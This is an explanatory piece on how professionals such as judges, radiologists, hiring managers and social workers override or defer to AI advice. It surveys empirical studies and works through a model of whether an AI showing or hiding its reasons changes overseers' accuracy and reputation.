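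Overrides that are no better than random are harder to explain by reputation alone. In the forecasting example, the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, so random overrides would be right a quarter of the time. A less skilled forecaster's overrides are right a third of the time. A forecaster who wants to look skilled relies too much on weak information, but that information still has some predictive value. Judges whose overrides are no better than random are probably reacting to things that predict risk poorly or not at all.

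Angelova and colleagues found that the less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. In a survey, these judges also attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race than the skilled judges did. They detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, but the extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct. Angelova and colleagues interpret this response as an overreaction to a vivid event, but fear of blame could have the same effect, since the case reminds a judge of what a bad release can lead to.

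Hiring managers also do worse when they override more. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015, revised 2017), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired for jobs similar to data entry and call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could see the ratings but did not have to follow them. New workers stayed about 25% longer after a location introduced the test. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first weeks in paid training.

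Once the test was in place, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants. For each hire, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went unhired, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose five green applicants and five lower-rated yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. She has hired a yellow over four unhired greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, so her exception rate is 40%. The average rate was 22%.

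A high rate can be a good or a bad sign. In the paper's model, a manager's payoff from hiring someone is

(1 − k)a + kb,

where a is the worker's value to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager, and k is the weight the manager gives to it. Better private information about a leads to more exceptions and better hires. A higher k also leads to more exceptions, but to worse hires.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even compared with other managers at the same location with similar applicants. Their hires did not produce more per hour, so these managers were apparently not accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity. This suggests that bias or mistaken beliefs caused many of the exceptions. The evidence is weaker than for the judges, because the firms did not assign applicants at random and the data do not include job offers. A manager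 who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned down an offer would be counted as making an exception.

Concern for reputation could be part of the hiring managers' bias, b. A firm can check both the applicant's rating and how long the new worker stays, and Weitzner expects too many overrides under these conditions. But if less skilled managers were imitating skilled ones, override rates should be a poor guide to skill, as in the main forecasting example. When the AI in that example is weaker and right 65% of the time, less skilled forecasters override in 42% of cases and skilled ones in 38%. Imitation could therefore still produce a small version of the pattern among hiring managers, though differences in personal bias are a simpler explanation.

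### Mistakes that need no audience

Radiologists misuse AI advice even in an experiment where their answers affect no patient and no promotion. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. Depending on the case, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. The combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists counted as the correct answer.

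The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%, so radiologists have useful information that this AI lacks. The best possible combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

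The average hides two opposite effects. Advice improved diagnoses when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and made them worse when the AI was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists revise their opinions, using the formula

log odds after advice = b × log of the AI's evidence + d × log odds before advice.

The AI's evidence is measured by how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would have b = d = 1 and would count only evidence they had not already considered. The version that fits the data best has b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. In this version, radiologists give the AI too little weight and treat its opinion as independent of theirs, although both come from the same X-ray.

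Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition, and that a radiologist puts the probability for one patient at 30% because of a faint shadow. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow. Its estimate adds no new information, so she should stay at 30%. If she instead treats it as separate evidence at full weight, she multiplies her odds by 3.9, the ratio of the odds at 30% to the odds at 10%, and her estimate rises to 62%. With the estimated weights, it rises to 40%.

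Giving the AI's advice too little weight does not by itself make the advice harmful. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone with only this bias (and d equal to 1) changes a decision only when it is right to do so, though not often enough. Double counting is needed to explain why uncertain AI predictions make diagnoses worse.

This limits what reputation can explain. A radiologist who wanted to look independent would stay close to her first opinion, which might account for a low b but not for moving in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues also offered some of the radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference. If radiologists had been knowingly sacrificing accuracy to protect their image, the bonus should have changed their answers at least a little.

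The study also tested whether radiologists, fearing liability for a missed diagnosis, would raise an estimate after seeing the AI's but never lower it. They did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was there, which rules out this explanation. The results would still fit a subtler explanation based on blame, in which a confident negative from the AI could excuse a missed diagnosis, while an AI probability of 30% could later be held against a doctor who had ignored it. Nobody could sue over the study's old cases, so such fears could have affected the answers only as a habit from daily work.

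Other research also points to mistaken beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin (2026), who found that people with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gain more from AI assistance. Experience and unaided accuracy do not reliably predict who gains. Almog cites a controlled experiment by Caplin and colleagues (2025) in which the gains from AI advice depended heavily on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy and on how they formed beliefs. He also cites Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), who found that people struggle to recognise how much their private information is worth and to revise their beliefs accordingly. An overseer with this problem could override too often in some cases and too rarely in others.

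A general dislike of algorithms seems less likely to be the cause. *Algorithm aversion* means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. People may doubt the algorithm's ability, or they may be uncomfortable using it however good it is. Antoniou (2025) looked for both in an online experiment, reported in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*. Participants were told that either human economists or AI chatbots had written five answers to economic questions, then judged whether the answers were correct. They did not systematically favour answers attributed to humans.

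The participants were not professionals defending their own expertise, so the result may not apply to a judge or a radiologist, though it suggests that aversion to AI advice depends on the task. People marking somebody else's answer do not have to give up an opinion of their own, and nobody thinks less of them for agreeing with a chatbot. If overrides are common only where people have an opinion to defend, either overconfidence or concern for reputation could explain them.

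### A trial in which advice helped

Social workers in Colorado made better decisions with an algorithm than without one, and probably better than the algorithm would have made alone. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in one county's child-protection agency from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five people met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random half of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's history with the agency.

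The trial covered 4,681 children. Those whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those whose teams could not. A broader index of harm, which also included emergency admissions and visits related to drugs, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a modest effect that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams achieved this without investigating more families.

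They also achieved it without following the score. Children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated when the team could see the score than when it could not. The score predicts how much danger a child is in, whereas the team has to decide whether a visit would help, so judging the teams by how often they acted on high scores would have wrongly suggested that the tool had failed. Grimon and Mills estimate that automatic decisions, or a rule requiring an investigation above a certain score, would have led to worse results. The estimate is indirect because the law did not allow them to let the algorithm decide alone.

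The agency introduced the tool with unusual care. Before the trial, workers practised on examples in which the score was misleading. State law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the score is low, and forbids one if the allegation falls short of abuse or neglect, however high the score. Workers knew which information the algorithm used, and that it could not take the new allegation into account. Managers encouraged them to look at the score, but they faced no professional consequences if they didn't. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

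Almog suggests that the training and the managers' encouragement may have reduced the stigma of using AI. One team member, usually the supervisor, read the score out to the group, which should have discouraged people from using it if being seen to use AI were always embarrassing. But everybody knew that a competent worker would consult the score and would often have good reason to depart from it, so neither consulting it nor departing from it was evidence of low skill. The team also had to decide unanimously, which made it hard to credit or blame any one member.

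The trial cannot confirm this explanation, because it varied only access to the score. The same workers, with the same training and managers, handled both groups of families. A clear division of labour could explain the success just as well. The algorithm summarised the family's past and the workers concentrated on the new allegation, which reduced the risk of counting evidence twice. Notes from the meetings support this account, as teams with the score paid more attention to family structure and to changes in the family's circumstances. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases.

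All four tools are old by the standards of 2026. The bail algorithm dates from 2016, the X-ray model from 2019 and the hiring test from 2015 or earlier. The child-protection score comes from a simple statistical model trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. Despite its age, the bail algorithm predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning method. But unlike current AI systems, none of the tools could read a caller's account or a doctor's notes. Where privacy rules allow an AI to see such material, overseers will have less information that the AI lacks, and fewer of their overrides will be justified.

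### Changing only who sees the override

To measure the effect of reputation, a study has to change who can see the override and keep everything else the same. Almog explains that ordinary records rarely allow this. Judges face more scrutiny before an election, but also a higher risk of losing their jobs, so either could explain a change in their decisions. Albright's study of Kentucky has a different limitation, because the new law changed the recommendations themselves.

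Almog wrote in March 2026 that no existing study in courts, hospitals or hiring could establish whether concern for one's image contributes to the underuse of AI. The Upwork experiment has the variation needed to test this, but its participants were freelancers labelling images. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on judges, doctors or recruiters.

A hospital could test whether reputation explains overrides by randomly dividing its radiologists into two groups and telling everyone what the department head would see at the annual review. The head would see diagnostic accuracy for both groups, but how often each radiologist had overridden the AI for only one. Both groups would use the same software on similar scans, under the same rules for pay and promotion. If they overrode the AI equally often and in the same kinds of cases, reputation would not explain the overrides, and the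 hospital could concentrate on training people to judge their own accuracy. If they differed, the difference would measure the effect of letting the head see how often radiologists override the AI.

The hospital should compare the groups separately on scans the AI flags and scans it clears, because fear of blame could make a radiologist override the AI less often on one kind and more often on the other, with no change in the total. It should also ask radiologists to record an opinion before they see the AI's answer, as the Upwork workers did.

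A third group of radiologists, whose override rates would go to a colleague with no say over their pay or promotion, would help to separate career concerns from embarrassment. If this group behaved like the radiologists whose rates the department head could see, being watched would matter more than the watcher's influence over their careers.

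## How an AI's reasons affect whether it persuades the overseer

An AI can show an overseer its reasons or only its recommendation. If she sees the reasons, she can understand why she and the AI disagree, which affects whether she should defer to it. Li and colleagues model this choice, first for an overseer who cares only about being right and then for one with career concerns. They find that even when she has no career concerns, an AI that hides its reasons can persuade her in cases where an AI that shows them cannot.

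### Attention and comprehension

Suppose a radiologist checks two places on a scan, left and right, and each may show a spot. In one place, a spot means the patient is ill and no spot means the patient is healthy. A spot in the other place means nothing. Each place is equally likely to be the one that matters.

The radiologist needs two skills. *Attention* is the probability that she notices a spot that is there. *Comprehension* is the probability that she correctly judges which place matters. The AI has these skills too, and its errors are unrelated to hers. Li and colleagues assume at first that neither the radiologist nor the AI sees a spot that isn't there.

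The patient is ill with probability γ, and the probability of a meaningless spot is λ. We assume that γ is less than 0.5 and that λ is no greater than γ. The radiologist's attention and comprehension are a and c, and the AI's are A and C. In the example below, γ = 0.4, λ = 0.3, a = 0.5, A = 0.9 and C = 0.9.

The radiologist makes an initial diagnosis, receives the AI's recommendation and then makes a final diagnosis. She and the AI each diagnose illness only if they see a spot in the place they think matters. The radiologist in the example does this only if her comprehension is above about 74%. If she were less sure which place mattered, she would diagnose illness if she saw a spot in either place.

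Suppose she thinks the patient is healthy and the AI recommends a diagnosis of illness. In an *attention difference*, the AI has detected a spot that she missed in the place she considers important. In a *comprehension difference*, the AI has found nothing there either, and bases its recommendation on a spot in the other place. Outside medicine, a lawyer may overlook a contract clause that an AI finds, which is an attention difference. A hiring manager may regard a gap in a candidate's employment as a bad sign while the AI gives it no weight, which is a comprehension difference.

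### When the AI shows its reasons

After an attention difference, an AI that shows its reasons always persuades the radiologist, however skilled she is, because it shows her a real spot in the place she already thought decisive. If the AI considers the other place decisive, it must have found a spot there too, and two spots make illness certain.

A comprehension difference is harder to resolve because the radiologist has to decide whose judgment to trust. Suppose she thinks the left place matters and has seen a spot only on the right. The AI shows that it also found only the right spot, but treats it as the one that matters. If the AI is correct about this, the patient is ill. If she is correct, the patient is almost certainly healthy, unless both of them missed a spot on the left. The odds of illness are then

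[(1 − c) × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.715 + c × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.02] / (c × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6).

The first term in the numerator covers the cases where the AI has chosen the correct place. Its 0.715 is the probability that the left place has no meaningless spot, or has one that both the AI and the radiologist missed (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1). The second term covers the cases where the radiologist has chosen correctly but the patient is ill, with a left spot that both missed (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02). The denominator covers the cases where she has chosen correctly and the patient is healthy.

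She should change her diagnosis if the odds of illness are at least 1, which is the case when her comprehension is about 93.7% or lower. With 80% comprehension, she would put the chance of illness at 78% and follow the AI. With 95% comprehension, she would put it at 44% and keep her diagnosis, and with perfect comprehension she would put it at 3%.

The general condition for following the AI is

c ≤ C(r + m) / [(1 − C)g + Cr + (2C − 1)m],

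where r = (1 − λ)/λ, g = (1 − γ)/γ and m = (1 − a)(1 − A), the probability that both miss the same spot. The threshold rises with the AI's comprehension. In the example it is even slightly higher than the AI's comprehension of 0.9, so a radiologist who is a little better than the AI at judging which place matters should still give way. This is because illness is more common than a meaningless spot, so a spot is in itself some evidence that it lies in the place that matters.

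### When the AI hides its reasons

Suppose the radiologist's comprehension is perfect, so she knows that the left place matters, and she has again seen a spot only on the right. If the AI disagrees with her and shows only its recommendation, she has to consider both that it may have found a spot on the left that she missed and that it may have relied on the meaningless one on the right.

The probability that the patient is ill and she missed the left spot is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In that case there are spots in both places, so the AI recommends a diagnosis of illness with probability 0.9 whichever place it relies on, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The patient is healthy with probability 0.6. The AI then recommends a diagnosis of illness only if it chooses the wrong place and finds the spot there, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and gives 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054. Given this recommendation, the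 chance of illness is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.054), or 77%, so she should follow the AI.

The same figure is also an average over the two causes. There is a 76% chance of an attention difference, in which case the patient is certainly ill, and a 24% chance of a comprehension difference, in which case the chance of illness is 3%. In what Li and colleagues call the "averaging effect", the more persuasive cause makes up for the less persuasive one, so the radiologist accepts advice she would have rejected, usually rightly, if she had known that it rested on the right spot.

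With reasons hidden, the condition for following the AI after seeing a spot in the other place becomes

c ≤ [Cr + (1 − a)] / [(1 − C)g + Cr].

In the example, the right side is about 1.16. Comprehension cannot exceed 1, so the AI persuades every radiologist. If a radiologist has seen no spots, the AI persuades her whatever the numbers are. Li and colleagues prove that hiding the reasons never lowers the threshold for this type of disagreement, and raises it whenever the overseer sometimes misses things and the AI's comprehension is imperfect.

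The effect is larger for inattentive overseers because they have more reason to suspect that they missed something. The table shows the highest comprehension at which a radiologist still follows the AI after a comprehension difference, for different levels of attention and with everything else held fixed.

| Radiologist's attention | AI shows its reasons | AI hides its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.7% | 100% |
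| 85% | 93.4% | 100% |
| 90% | 93.4% | 97.8% |
| 95% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
| 100% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

A radiologist who never misses a spot knows that every disagreement is about comprehension, so hiding the reasons makes no difference to her.

A higher threshold means the AI can persuade people with more skill, but those above the threshold may follow it less often than if it gave reasons. For example, a radiologist with perfect comprehension and 90% attention follows the AI in 67% of these disagreements if it shows its reasons and in 51% if it hides them. Without reasons, she rejects the advice whenever she has seen a spot in the place that doesn't matter, even if the AI has found one she missed in the place that does.

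### Persuasion without accuracy

Seeing an AI's reasons cannot make an overseer less accurate if she only wants to be right and interprets them correctly, because she can ignore any that don't help her. Hiding the reasons makes the AI more persuasive but usually makes the overseer less accurate. In the example, a radiologist with perfect comprehension and 50% attention is right 80% of the time when working alone, 95.1% with an AI that hides its reasons, and 98% with one that shows them.

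A little over half of the 2.9-point loss comes from healthy patients. The AI relies on the meaningless spot, and the radiologist accepts a recommendation she would have rejected if she had seen the reason for it.

The rest comes from cases in which the AI and the radiologist agree. Suppose she misses a spot on the left and thinks the patient is healthy. The AI has found that spot but wrongly considers the place on the right decisive, sees nothing there and also recommends "healthy". If it showed its reasons, she would learn about the spot and change her diagnosis, as any radiologist in the example with comprehension above about 85% should. If it shows only its recommendation, she sees that it agrees with her and keeps her mistaken diagnosis. A hospital that displayed the AI's findings only after a disagreement would lose these corrections too.

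Hiding the reasons can therefore raise accuracy only if something else distorts the overseer's decision, such as a wish to protect her reputation.

### Disagreements in which hiding reasons backfires

Hiding its reasons makes the AI better at persuading the radiologist to add a diagnosis, as in the case above, but worse at persuading her to drop one. When she diagnoses illness and the AI disagrees, she has seen a real spot that the AI may have missed, so the possibility of an oversight now supports her diagnosis. If the AI shows its reasons, she gives way when her comprehension is below about 85%. If it hides them, the threshold falls to about 73%. The model requires comprehension of at least 74% in this example, so the AI never persuades her.

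The original result also depends on the kind of attention mistakes that people and AI make. If they never overlooked a spot but sometimes saw one that wasn't there, a spot that only the AI reported would have to be a false alarm, because the radiologist would have noticed a real one. A difference in attention would then be the less persuasive cause of disagreement, and hiding the AI's reasons would lower the threshold for accepting a diagnosis of illness.

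Real tools make both kinds of mistake. Li and colleagues prove that their result survives false alarms if these are rare enough, but in the example the proof only covers rates of up to about 1.5 in 100,000 for the radiologist. The effect itself persists at much higher rates. If the radiologist and the AI each saw a spot in 10% of empty places, a radiologist with perfect comprehension who had seen only the right spot would put the chance of illness at 68% after an unexplained recommendation. She would put it at 4% if she knew that the AI had also found nothing on the left.

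### Early evidence from hospitals and a fashion company

The evidence that Li and colleagues cite comes mostly from older tools. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital for ten months from January 2019. Radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly changed their opinions after seeing the AI's results, while those looking for breast cancer mostly ignored those results. Both groups had to give their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

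Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the source of the disagreements. Finding lung cancer depends mainly on spotting a nodule, whereas breast imaging depends more on interpreting what is visible. The radiologists' comments fit this explanation. One lung specialist said that the tool occasionally picked up things that she had looked at and "totally ignored". A breast specialist said that deciding what to do about an abnormality took much more discernment than finding it.

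But the departments differed in other ways. Each breast radiologist typically evaluated more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Lung specialists could examine a marked area by scrolling through many thin slices of a CT scan, which is less possible with mammograms. Breast specialists also complained that their tool marked a lot of harmless tissue, and the model predicts less persuasion when false alarms are the main error. The study cannot show whether the breast specialists were wrong to ignore the AI, because the patients' long-term outcomes were unavailable.

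The study also does not compare AI with and without reasons, since none of the tools explained its results. The lung and breast tools did mark the suspicious areas, though, which gives a radiologist much of what she needs to work out why she and the AI disagree. If the mark is on something she has already examined and dismissed, she knows she has not overlooked it. Li and colleagues count an AI as uninterpretable if it flags abnormalities without showing how it weighs them. But in their two-feature model, if an AI showed everything it had found along with a diagnosis of illness, the radiologist would learn whether she had missed something in the place she thinks matters, so hiding only the weights would not produce the averaging effect.

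*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a multinational fashion company. Employees decided how many products to send to each store, with advice from either an interpretable or an uninterpretable algorithm of similar quality. When they felt very uncertain, they followed the uninterpretable algorithm more often and performed better with it.

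The higher acceptance fits the averaging effect, but the better performance does not, because an overseer who cares only about accuracy and reasons correctly should do at least as well with the interpretable algorithm. DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 employees and proposed two other explanations. One is that people who could see how the interpretable algorithm worked overestimated their understanding and rejected good advice, which the paper calls "overconfident troubleshooting". The other is that employees may have trusted the uninterpretable algorithm because respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. Overconfidence would strengthen the averaging effect in the model, since someone who overrates her own comprehension resists a comprehension difference even more. The colleagues' involvement, however, could make people follow an algorithm whether or not it showed its reasons.

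Li and colleagues also cite Clement, Ren and Curley (2024), who found that clinicians followed AI recommendations for anti-rejection drugs more closely when they did not see explanations of the individual recommendations. *Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence-Aided Immunosuppression Decisions* (Clement, 2020), an earlier abstract on the same kind of decision, reported that disclosing the AI's reasoning or confidence did not change how much clinicians trusted it. Both findings can be true, since people may follow advice more closely without saying that they trust its source more.

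### Newer experiments in which reasons persuade

In more recent experiments, by contrast, explanations made people rely on AI more. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked 257 medical students in China to choose drugs for patients in 15 written cases. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, and then revised their answers. Half of the students also read an explanation written by GPT-4o. The advice was right 73% of the time, while the students had scored 62% on similar questions without it.

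Explanations raised the probability that students assigned to the correct drug by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The average effect was a gain of about 3.3 points because the AI was usually right.

Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the students' revisions. When the AI explained its recommendations, students revised as if it were right 88% of the time in cases where it was right, and 79% of the time in cases where it was wrong. For example, suppose a student gives one drug a 30% chance of being the right choice before the AI recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, she should raise her estimate to 82%. If she treats the AI as 88% accurate, she raises it to 93%.

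Showing the AI's uncertainty did not stop its explanations from misleading students. Some students saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each, and others saw a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explanations reduced accuracy by 6.6 points in the first group and 3.1 in the second. Competent students who were aware of their own uncertainty were especially vulnerable. Explanations raised their accuracy by only 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong.

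These results are hard to reconcile with the model of attention and comprehension. The written cases presented all the evidence in a few lines, so most disagreements were probably about what the evidence meant. For such disagreements, the model predicts that reasons make highly competent people less willing to follow the AI and don't change how willing others are. Instead, explanations made students revise their answers more.

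The likely cause is that the AI in the model truthfully reports what it detected and which feature it treated as decisive, whereas a language model writes an argument for its answer. Khanna and colleagues argue that this argument is equally fluent whether the answer is right or wrong. Someone who takes fluency as a sign of accuracy will then give the AI's advice too much weight.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a similar result from a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its answers in plain language. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady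 even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, but medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

The physicians' resistance fits a comprehension threshold, since they knew enough to compare the AI's argument with their own knowledge. But their resistance weakened when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming an opinion, particularly if the suggestion came with an explanation. In the model, this order would not matter to an overseer who combined all the evidence correctly. In practice, a hospital that wants doctors to evaluate an AI's reasons independently should probably ask for their own diagnosis first, as the hospital in Lebovitz and colleagues' study did.

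Explanations can also help experts without affecting what they think of the AI. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone, and that the gain did not depend on their experience. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations had no significant effect on health professionals' trust in a model, satisfaction with it or understanding of how it reached its recommendations.

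None of these experiments reported separately on cases where people overlooked evidence and cases where they interpreted it differently. The study of dermatologists used eye tracking, which could help distinguish the two. If a doctor never looked at the feature the AI relied on, the disagreement is probably an attention difference, and the model predicts that she will accept the AI's diagnosis once it points out the feature.

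## When hiding the AI's reasons improves accuracy

Hiding an AI's reasons may benefit an overseer who wants to look skilled, because her response to a disagreement reveals less about her when nobody can tell what the disagreement was about. An overseer who only wants to be right gains nothing from it. Li and colleagues add reputation to their model of attention and comprehension, and prove that hiding the reasons can then make final decisions more accurate.

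### Skilled and less skilled radiologists

As in the earlier example, 40% of patients are ill, radiologists notice half of the spots that are there, and the AI notices 90% of them and chooses the place that matters 90% of the time. Suppose now that radiologists differ in comprehension. A quarter are skilled and always know which place matters, while the rest are less skilled and are right about it 87% of the time. Each radiologist knows which group she belongs to.

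The radiologist cares only about her reputation. Before the AI answers, she records the spots she has seen, the place she considers decisive and her first diagnosis. The evaluator sees this record, the AI's recommendation, the final diagnosis and, if the AI shows them, its reasons. The evaluator never learns whether the patient was ill. Li and colleagues are modeling workplaces that require a documented analysis before the AI's advice appears. They argue that a radiologist has no reason to falsify the record, because agreeing with the AI's reasoning improves her reputation.

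### A comprehension difference, step by step

In the earlier example of a comprehension difference, the radiologist and the AI both find a spot only on the right, but only the AI considers the right side decisive. The radiologist thinks the patient is healthy, and the AI recommends a diagnosis of illness.

A skilled radiologist who can see the AI's reasons puts the chance of illness at about 3%, as before, and should keep her diagnosis. For a less skilled radiologist, the odds of illness are

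[0.13 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.715 + 0.87 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.02] / (0.87 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6) = 2.17.

This is a 68% chance, so she should follow the AI.

If skilled and less skilled radiologists each did what was best for accuracy, the skilled would resist the AI and the less skilled would follow it. The evaluator could then tell which group a radiologist belonged to from her response, so resisting would raise her reputation to 1 and following would lower it to 0. Less skilled radiologists would therefore resist too. In equilibrium both groups resist, because the evaluator would still conclude that anyone who followed the AI was less skilled, and less skilled radiologists knowingly give a diagnosis that is wrong 68% of the time.

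If the AI shows only its recommendation, a skilled radiologist knows the AI may have found a spot she missed. She puts the chance of illness at 77% and follows the recommendation. A less skilled radiologist puts the chance at 86%, and can follow the recommendation without revealing that she is less skilled.

| AI's reasons | Chance of illness if she is skilled | Chance of illness if she is less skilled | Reputation if she follows | Reputation if she resists |
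|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 3% | 68% | 0 | 0.11 |
| Hidden | 77% | 86% | 0.19 | 0 |

In their main text, Li and colleagues set the two positive reputations equal to the original share of skilled radiologists, which is 0.25 here. The exact values are lower because a disagreement is itself a mild sign of low skill, and their appendix allows for this. Less skilled radiologists have a comprehension difference of this kind on 4.5% of scans, compared with 1.7% for skilled ones. The radiologist's reputation therefore falls as soon as the disagreement appears. Her final diagnosis can't restore it, but the wrong one can still reduce it to zero.

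### Why the evaluator is not deceived

The evaluator's estimates of skill remain accurate when the AI hides its reasons. For example, 19% of radiologists with a reputation of 0.19 are skilled. When the AI shows its reasons, the evaluator knows that less skilled radiologists copy skilled ones, and so gives no credit for resisting the AI's advice. When the reasons are hidden, everyone follows the advice, and the evaluator knows this and doesn't blame anyone for following it.

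In both cases the two groups pool on the same act, and the AI's design determines which one. Hiding the reasons removes evidence that would have made following the AI look bad or resisting it look good.

Hiding the AI's reasons also takes away evidence about the radiologist's skill. When the AI shows its reasons, the evaluator can compare the place the AI chose with the place the radiologist recorded. Skilled radiologists agree with the AI about the place on 90% of scans, and less skilled ones on about 80%. One scan is weak evidence, but if a radiologist agreed on 90 out of 100, the evaluator's odds that she is skilled would rise by a factor of about 50. The model covers only one decision. A hospital that reviewed hundreds of them could find out who was skilled even if every less skilled radiologist copied the right final diagnoses.

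### How rare skilled overseers must be

According to the paper's Proposition 3, if the share of skilled overseers is below a certain cut-off, final decisions are more accurate on average when the AI hides its reasons.

In the example, hiding the reasons raises the accuracy of less skilled radiologists from 92.3% to 93.7%. They gain 1.65 percentage points by following the AI after comprehension differences. They lose 0.26 points on scans where both they and the AI diagnosed the patient as healthy, because they no longer learn that the AI found a spot they had missed. If they cared only about accuracy, they would reach 94.1% with the reasons shown. Copying skilled radiologists therefore lowers their accuracy by 1.7 points, and hiding the reasons recovers 1.4 of these.

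Skilled radiologists lose the 2.9 points calculated earlier. If s is the share of skilled radiologists, hiding the reasons raises average accuracy when

s × 2.88 < (1 − s) × 1.39,

or when s is below 0.326. So it pays if fewer than about a third of radiologists are skilled.

| Share of skilled radiologists | Average accuracy, reasons shown | Average accuracy, reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.9% | 93.9% |
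| 25% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| 75% | 96.6% | 94.8% |

The cut-off in the paper's proof is much lower, only 1.4% in the example, because the proof allows for the worst case, in which hiding the reasons would make skilled overseers wrong every time. The proof shows that a cut-off exists, but a hospital would have to estimate the real one from its own figures.

That estimate depends heavily on how much worse less skilled radiologists are than the AI at judging which place matters. If their comprehension were 80% instead of 87%, hiding the reasons would raise their accuracy by 3.7 points, and would improve overall accuracy as long as fewer than 56% of radiologists were skilled. If their comprehension were 90%, the same as the AI's, the gain would be 0.4 points and the cut-off would be 12%.

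Employees at the fashion company performed better with the algorithm they could not interpret. The averaging effect alone does not explain this, but Li and colleagues suggest that Proposition 3 may. However, the experiment did not vary what the employees' managers could see, and the researchers who ran it gave explanations that do not involve reputation.

### Skilled overseers must be willing to follow

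Hidden reasons protect less skilled radiologists only if skilled ones follow the AI too. A skilled radiologist who has seen a spot only in the place that doesn't matter will do so if

1 − a ≥ (1 − C)(1 − γ)/γ,

where a is her attention, C is the AI's comprehension and γ is the share of patients who are ill. In the example, she must miss spots at least 1.5 times as often as the AI chooses the wrong place. The AI is wrong about the place 10% of the time, so she must miss at least 15% of spots. If she rarely overlooked anything, she would correctly suspect that the AI was relying on the meaningless spot.

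| Attention of all radiologists | Skilled radiologists' accuracy when the AI hides its reasons | Less skilled radiologists' accuracy | Hiding pays if the share of skilled is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.9 points | +1.4 points | 33% |
| 80% | −2.1 points | +1.5 points | 41% |
| 85% | −2.0 points | +1.5 points | 43% |
| 90% | −1.4 points | −0.8 points | Never |

As skilled radiologists' attention improves up to 85%, hiding the AI's reasons becomes more attractive because they need its findings less. Just above 85%, the benefit of hiding them disappears. Skilled radiologists start to resist the AI's advice whenever they have seen the spot on the other side, less skilled ones copy them, and both groups lack the AI's findings. A hospital that overestimates how often its best radiologists miss things could therefore make everyone less accurate by hiding the reasons.

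### Copying must be easy

The argument also requires that less skilled overseers can copy skilled ones without being caught. Li and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the reasons may no longer help if audits or documentation rules make a skilled person's override hard to imitate.

In the example, hiding the AI's reasons would reduce accuracy if less skilled radiologists could not imitate a justified override. They would then have nothing to gain from resisting the AI's advice and could use its reasons as well as their skill allowed. Their accuracy would be 94.1% with the reasons shown and 93.7% with them hidden. For skilled radiologists, the figures would be 98.0% and 95.1%.

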